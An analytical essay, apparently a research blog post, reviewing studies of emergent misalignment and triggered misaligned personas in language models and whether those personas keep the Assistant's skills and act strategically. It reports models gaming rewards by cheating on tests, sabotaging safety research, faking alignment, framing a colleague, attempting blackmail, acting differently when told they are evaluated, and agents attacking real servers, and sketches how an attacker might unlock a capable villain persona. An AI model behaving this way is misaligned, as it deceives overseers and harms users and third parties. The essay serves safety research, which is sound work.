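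The habit may also have spread through the training data rather than through anything the two characters share. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model's own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, became examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Skills could spread in the same way if a developer reuses the model's good solutions as examples, but those examples would again show the Assistant using the skills.

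Zhao and colleagues' experiments avoid this loop, and their result was different. Their mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained a fresh model to mention goblins under it, the habit stayed almost entirely confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. Across three prompts, training the habit only under a special prompt produced goblins in just 0.4% of answers elsewhere. If the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. Once the default persona has a behaviour, training it under another persona apparently strengthens it under other prompts too.

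The Assistant is already good at coding before anyone trains the model to respond to a trigger, so coding is like a habit that the default persona learned first. This makes it more likely that a triggered persona will share the skill. It also suggests that training the triggered persona on clumsy code might make the Assistant's code clumsier.

### Whether post-training adds skills or brings them out

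Many AI developers think that post-training teaches a model little that is fundamentally new, and instead elicits abilities that the base model already had but seldom displayed. If they are right, the network was already good at programming before the Assistant became its usual character, and it would be odd if that ability belonged to the Assistant alone.

Marks and colleagues call this question very poorly understood and cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training data, as we would expect if post-training mostly brings out what is already there. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles and found that they seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Both results can be right, because some skills may be easier to add than others,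 and a small model has more left to learn. Reinforcement learning can also, in principle, create skill from nothing. Marks and colleagues point out that networks that started from random weights became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games.

Even if post-training only elicits skills the base model already had, a triggered persona might not benefit from it. Base models often write worse code than they are capable of, and post-training could correct this only when the Assistant is speaking. The network would then have the ability, but only the Assistant would tend to use it, so another character would still write mediocre code. Conversely, a new skill might end up in parts of the network that every character uses. Knowing whether post-training elicited a skill or created it therefore doesn't settle which characters can use it.

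Some evidence suggests that post-training affects more than the text the Assistant writes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting and no Assistant in it. The model always changed the subject. This is again a habit, which developers reinforce unusually strongly.

A description can also be enough to give a character access to a skill. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The network could already write German, so the training only had to link that skill to Pangolin. It presumably learned German in pre-training, so the experiment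 doesn't show whether a description would also be enough for skills learned in post-training.

A direct test would use a skill that no base model could have, such as decoding a newly invented cipher. Experimenters could teach the cipher to the Assistant, plant a trigger for a malicious character using examples that contain no ciphers, and then ask both characters to decode new messages. If lucky guesses were practically impossible, and the Assistant decoded 80% of the messages and the malicious character 76%, capability retention would be 0.95 and the skill would belong to the network. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, since the malicious character might refuse to help. The experimenters could check for refusal by giving it a message that it would have a reason to decode.

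### The argument that misaligned personas stay near human ability

Some people think we needn't worry much about the skills of misaligned characters, because those characters come from human writing. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, made this argument on *1a3orn's shortform*, in an exchange that began with 1a3orn's post about a Claude model's objections to its own retraining.

Habryka argued that a model playing a misaligned persona is still largely following the pre-training text. He reasoned that nothing has optimised its ways of thinking for gaining power, so its capabilities are "probably roughly capped at a human level". In emergent misalignment, all the bad traits appear together, which he saw as cartoonish and as a sign that such a model isn't pursuing bad ends very hard. He instead fears systems that would undermine their overseers because doing so helps with almost any goal,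 and he expects reinforcement learning to produce them while making personas matter less.

Another commenter, who was working on an essay about AIs as personas, took the argument seriously but thought it far from certain. Current assistants already have capabilities no character in the pre-training text had, such as knowing the special syntax for calling software tools. The network seems to infer that the Assistant knows this syntax, and otherwise keeps portraying a recognisable character. So a persona can learn things no human knew and still be a persona. Habryka thought there was little uncertainty and offered to bet on it.

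Tool-calling syntax shows that a persona's knowledge can go beyond the pre-training text, but it is weak evidence that the persona's intelligence can, since a human programmer could learn the syntax in an afternoon.

Two mathematical results from 2026 provide a much better test. In May, *The Decoder* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In October, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that most computer scientists had believed impossible. No character in the pre-training text could have done either. If the Assistant did this work, personas are not generally limited to human ability.

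Habryka could still hold his position despite these results. He could say that reinforcement learning produced the mathematical ability and that the models had by then moved far from anything in the pre-training text. His claim about misaligned personas concerns a model that goes back to imitating human villains, and nobody has reported asking a triggered villain persona to settle a conjecture. The published ability tests don't resolve this because they use school-level word problems and multiple-choice science questions, which a character limited to human ability could answer.

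One of Habryka's own observations may count against the limit. He noted that the exact wording of a question used to greatly affect the quality of the answer, and that this effect has mostly disappeared with more reinforcement learning. He meant this as evidence that personas matter less. But if models now work well under almost any prompt, they may also work well under one that contains a trigger. Training would then have moved the skill out of the Assistant and into whatever all the characters share. A third participant in 1a3orn's thread expected something like this, arguing that reinforcement learning builds on the machinery for predicting people and doesn't create new agents from scratch.

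The limit also depends on which character the network is simulating. A triggered Hitler persona comes from history books, so a network that matches ability to character would give it no special talent for computer science. For a malicious AI persona, the relevant text includes descriptions of real AI systems, since Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier systems enters the pre-training text of later ones. As that text includes more accounts of AIs proving theorems, there is less reason to expect a network simulating an evil AI to limit it to human intelligence. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, argues that the persona account is already an incomplete model of how AI behaves, so this kind of reasoning may be of limited use in either direction.

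A character limited to human ability could still match the best human specialist in every subject, which would make it far more capable than any individual.

### Making malice bring incompetence

A developer might deliberately try to make misaligned characters incompetent by arranging the training text so that malicious AIs are also bad at their work, until the network can hardly portray one trait without the other. An attacker who fine-tuned such a model to be evil, or found a trigger for an evil persona, would then get an incompetent AI.

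Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better or worse. Such text could perhaps also change how competent a villainous persona is. Malice and incompetence don't seem to be linked at present, at least in GPT-4o, where strengthening the toxic persona feature made answers more malicious without making them less correct.

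A link between two traits works in both directions, however, and this could make the cure worse than the disease. Suppose that the network gives 97% of the weight to a competent, honest Assistant, 2% to a well-meaning but incompetent one and 1% to a malicious one. The incompetent Assistant's programs crash 60% of the time and the competent one's 5%. If the malicious character is skilled, its programs also crash 5% of the time, and a training example in which the Assistant's program crashes leaves its weight slightly below 1%. If the developer has made villains incompetent, with a crash rate of 60%, the malicious character's weight after one crash is

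(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.97 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.60) ≈ 9%.

After two crashes, it is 27%. The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from Bayes' rule. A model that has learned that incompetent people are often malicious might become malicious after clumsy but innocent fine-tuning. Developers could reduce this danger by including many kind but incompetent characters in the text, so that mistakes remain better evidence of incompetence than of malice.

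The more common objection is that an attacker could ask for a brilliant villain. A network that can write brilliant characters and evil ones can probably combine them, and fiction has many examples. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out a good deal of literature. Later training could also weaken the link between skills and the Assistant, since reinforcement learning on hard problems might teach the network that whoever speaks in the Assistant's turn is good at solving them.

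Prompting may not be enough to undo the link. Zhao and colleagues' reward-hacking model kept hacking when prompted not to, and incompetence might likewise persist when a model is prompted to be a genius. But an attacker who can fine-tune the model has stronger methods. In Jiao and colleagues' chess network, for example, retraining only the last layer restored most of the weakest player's missing skill.

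An attacker could also use the villain without making it more capable than the developer left it. The attacker would first ask the Assistant to solve the technical problem, described as something innocent, and then put the solution in the villain's prompt. The villain would need only enough skill to use the solution.

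## Whether a misaligned character uses its abilities for its own ends

A misaligned character that matched the Assistant on every exam would still do little damage if it used its skill only to make speeches. An exam supplies the goal, so it doesn't test whether the character can pursue one of its own. To do that, the character has to do more than sound evil. It has to keep the same goal from one step to the next, choose actions because they advance that goal, and stay quiet when talking would get it caught.

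A theatrical villain and a strategic one can behave very differently with the same knowledge. When a user wants money quickly, the theatrical villain recommends robbing a bank, while a strategic one that hoped to get into the user's accounts would probably give sensible advice and wait for a better opportunity.

### The case that the villainy is theatrical

The behaviour that made emergent misalignment famous is mostly crude villainy. Soon after the first results appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), called it stereotypical evil rather than strategic evil, because the models seemed to say whatever would sound worst at that moment. He thinks they deceive people only because deceiving people is evil, and that "they're not actually trying to fool anyone". He doubts that any single persona is responsible, and thinks the models draw on a range of cartoon villains.

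The working notes of reasoning models fit this description. After Wang and colleagues rewarded the models for bad answers, the notes sometimes mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and "DAN" (short for Do Anything Now, a well-known jailbreak). These are stock roles that have few goals beyond breaking rules.

Habryka, who argued that misaligned personas stay near human ability, also wrote that the best way to pursue bad objectives is to pretend to be perfectly aligned. A model that praises Nazis to a stranger loses its best chance of being trusted.

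Theatrical evil may also be temporary. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought the discovery of emergent misalignment was possibly the best AI news of 2025. He took it as a sign that a model's good traits are linked, so developers might get further with AI before it turns on them. But he expected that a much more capable system would eventually reflect on itself and work out its own goals, so he didn't think the discovery changed the final outcome.

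The usual test can catch only theatrical villains, which is a problem for the theatrical reading. A strategic character would answer the eight standard open questions politely and score as perfectly aligned. The test can also overstate misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B looked emergently misaligned by the usual method after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets, partly because the method counted answers that don't show a broad change of character.

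### Models that do harm and call themselves aligned

A character that followed Habryka's advice would do harm while describing itself as good, and some fine-tuned models do both. Anietta Weckauff and colleagues found such models in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B without triggers, one on insecure code and the others on bad advice about money, medicine, extreme sports, law and computer security respectively.

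The researchers asked each version 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous choices and sensitive social topics, ten times each, and had another model rate how harmful the answers were. Then, in 150 trials, they showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
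|---|---|---|
| Money, medicine or extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Computer security | 97% | 0% |
| Law | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas because what they say about themselves matches what they do. They call the other three inverted personas. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

The split also appeared when the models had to pick out their own writing. Each saw its real answer beside an invented one and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice correctly picked 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code model correctly picked 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. The invented answer was always meant to be harmful when the real one was harmless, and vice versa, so the models may have chosen whichever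 answer suited the character they took themselves to be, without recognising their own writing.

An inverted persona is probably a faulty portrayal of a character rather than a deliberate deception. Its answers are openly harmful. When the experimenters asked the models to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted ones scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A careful liar would have kept its score low. A preliminary look at the activations also found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the one for self-assessment. Fine-tuning could therefore change how a model acts without much changing how it describes itself, and that mismatch would not be deliberate.

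The ten-try figures also make these personas look steadier than they are. If a model gave a harmful answer to each question only 21% of the time, ten tries would still turn up at least one for

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

of the questions. All six models did produce fewer harmful answers in a single run, so the misaligned persona seems to come and go even in models that need no trigger.

### Characters that lose their shape

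A character that appears only intermittently will struggle to pursue a goal that takes many steps. It will struggle more if, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes, harmful fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to portray characters. To test this, Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, with secure code as a benign control. They had the models play 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5, ten times each.

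The ratings became more extreme. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The personas also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of a persona's repeated ratings of the same question).

The consistency of repeated ratings fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning that the ratings spread out four times as widely. But it also fell by 60% after secure code, so much of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Insecure code differs from secure code in how far an answer can swing. In GPT-4o, the same persona's ratings of the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

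The same models showed no detectable loss on MMLU, although the test used only 228 questions and could easily have missed a two-point drop. GPT-4o also made no mistakes on a simple task of looking up numbers in a table. A model can therefore do well on tests like these and still be worse at playing a consistent character, which is a good reason not to infer strategic ability from test scores.

Costa and Vicente also found that the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play toxic characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code, which were given no role to play, rated nearly every moral concern highly, including those two. This looks more like indiscriminate agreement than malice, so it fits poorly with the idea that insecure code simply brings out a villain.

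To look inside a network, they recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 personas and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the personas differ along:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. PR is 10 if the personas vary equally along ten directions and 1 if they vary along only one. At the network's last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two drops differed by only half a percentage point. At least by this measure, the collapse is therefore real but small.

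Narrow fine-tuning also changes the Assistant itself. In several families of open models, it seems to push all the roles a model can play in roughly the same direction, whether or not the model becomes misaligned. In the most misaligned models, the Assistant tends to move further than the other roles, though the comparison included only a handful of models from each family.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o. Compared with control models, models trained on bad advice showed the largest drop in an internal feature that is normally strongest on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Strengthening this feature again cut misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Weakening it made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", while strengthening it made them clear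 and practical. Some of the theatrical tone may therefore come from losing the Assistant's businesslike manner rather than from the villain.

It is hard to say how much this instability would hamper a real plot. If a villain had a 5% chance at each step of being permanently replaced by the Assistant, it would complete a 20-step plan only 36% of the time. But Costa and Vicente compared answers from separate conversations. Within a single task, the model's earlier text stays in its context, which probably helps to keep the character stable.

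### Misbehaviour with something to gain

The main evidence that a misaligned character is not merely acting comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned much more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research, pretending to be aligned and reasoning about harmful goals.

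Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, told the podcast host Qureshi (2026) that the sabotage was "a reasonable attempt". It happened in a real codebase, where the model was supposed to be helping with safety research. Evans also described cases in which the model noted privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should tell them something else. It then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. This lie had a purpose, but the model had written its plan in plain language that anyone checking the notes could read. Evans doesn't consider current models very strategic.

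Further training removed only part of the problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises the result: after standard alignment training, the model behaved safely on prompts that resembled a chat, but the misalignment persisted on agent tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of just answering. The agent setting thus works much like a trigger that nobody planted. It is a worrying one, because agent tasks are where skill matters most. (Evans didn't say whether the sabotage came from a model that had been through this extra training.)

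Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the findings with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used a scenario in which the model is a trading assistant with a chance to frame someone, and its employer will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. One version of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, framed someone in 71% of runs. The same version gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of the standard open questions, so it would have seemed nearly harmless to anyone who tested it only by chatting.

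The results varied widely between models. A GPT-OSS model with 20 billion parameters, trained in the same way, never framed the colleague but misbehaved in 14% of runs of a different scenario, which involved a system for monitoring the model. In a related experiment, another Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time, but a comparison model that had no chance to cheat in training also became more misaligned, so learning to cheat can't fully explain that figure. Some models trained on more varied loopholes have also learned to cheat often without any broader misalignment.

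Jose and Stastny had more consistent results with Llama 3.3 70B. Its misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, and stayed low in runs where it never did. They also tried to prevent this misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as an acceptable way to find flaws in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents. As with the inverted personas, the model's statements predicted its behaviour poorly.

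There is also evidence that some agents do harm without much scheming. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning the same Llama model on artificial records of an AI using tools. The resulting models leaked information and attempted blackmail more often than the original, but scored 0% on tests of scheming and of pretending to be aligned. Perhaps they would take a harmful option when the scenario offered one but wouldn't devise a covert plan themselves. The original model didn't scheme either, so the tests may have been too hard for it.

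### Willingness and skill in agent tests

None of these tests measures how skillfully the model did harm. In the monitoring scenario, Jose and Stastny count a run as misaligned if a judge objects to either the model's reasoning or its emails, so a clumsy threat counts as much as a subtle one. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same two scenarios and describes them as tests of willingness, since the model has no tools to carry anything out.

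The difference matters because harm requires both an attempt and success:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose a theatrical villain attempts sabotage in 60% of tasks and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while a strategic one attempts it in 10% of tasks and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Both do harm in 6% of tasks, but a test that counts only attempts makes the theatrical villain look six times as bad. The strategic one would be harder to notice and would probably become more dangerous as developers gave it more to do.

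Lack of skill can also distort the count of attempts in either direction. Golechha and colleagues dropped one of Anthropic's tests because a model had to decode a cipher to show misalignment, and most of the open models scored 0% because they couldn't read the message. In the monitoring scenario, they found the opposite error. The original judge had mistaken garbled text for strategic reasoning.

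A better test would ask the Assistant to attempt the same sabotage as part of an authorised security exercise, then compare the villain's success rate with the Assistant's. Experimenters could also vary how likely the villain is to get caught. If the villain is acting strategically rather than just playing a role, it should misbehave less often under close supervision.

Golechha and colleagues found weak evidence of the second pattern. Telling a misaligned Olmo model that it was in an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. In the monitoring scenario, whenever the model wrote about being tested, the judge rated the run as aligned. The researchers have little confidence in the effect because the samples were small and they tested only two models. The word "evaluation" might also simply bring back the Assistant persona.

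### Why the villains sound like villains

Limited ability is probably not the main reason for the theatrical style, at least in large models. Any model that can plot a thriller can write conspirators who keep quiet, and GPT-4o answered exam questions about as well after training on insecure code as before. Ability matters more for small models and for long tasks, where an unstable character could lose track of what it is doing.

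The training examples explain more. The malicious answers that Su and colleagues used are full of gloating, so it's no surprise that their villain personas gloat. But the insecure-code examples don't draw attention to the harm, so if models simply copied the manner of their examples, this training should have produced models that sabotage discreetly. It did on coding requests, but not on open questions.

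So the questions must account for much of this behavior. Asking what a model would do as ruler of the world invites a speech, and the model has nothing to gain by lying and nobody in particular to fool. The Olmo model framed its colleague in most runs but seldom said anything sinister in conversation, which shows how much can depend on the setting. However, it had learned by cheating for reward, not by copying malicious answers, so the kind of training may have contributed to the difference.

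*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) suggests that reward training produces a less dramatic kind of misbehaviour. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping with serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests thoroughly, but only when the prompt contained a stylistic trigger. By the end of training, it gave seriously harmful answers to triggered requests nearly as often as a model that had never learned the constitution. In 92% of those answers, it argued in its reasoning that the rules didn't apply to the request. The model without the constitution argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

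Unlike a stock villain, the character the trigger activated still referred to its principles and used its reasoning ability to get around them. Training rewarded thorough answers, so it also did not push the model to become less competent when the trigger appeared.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training of this sort could be one factor in two real incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets because it had convinced itself that they were simulated. Breaking into real systems takes far more skill than describing a plan for world domination, and in both cases the models were pursuing a task rather than declaring bad intentions.

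A villain learned from malicious examples could still do no more than talk like one when given a real task. The trading scenario would be an easy way to test this, using one of the models that Su and colleagues trained to turn evil at the word "SUDO". A strategic villain would send the firm a plausible report about the colleague, while a theatrical one would probably reveal its malice in the email.
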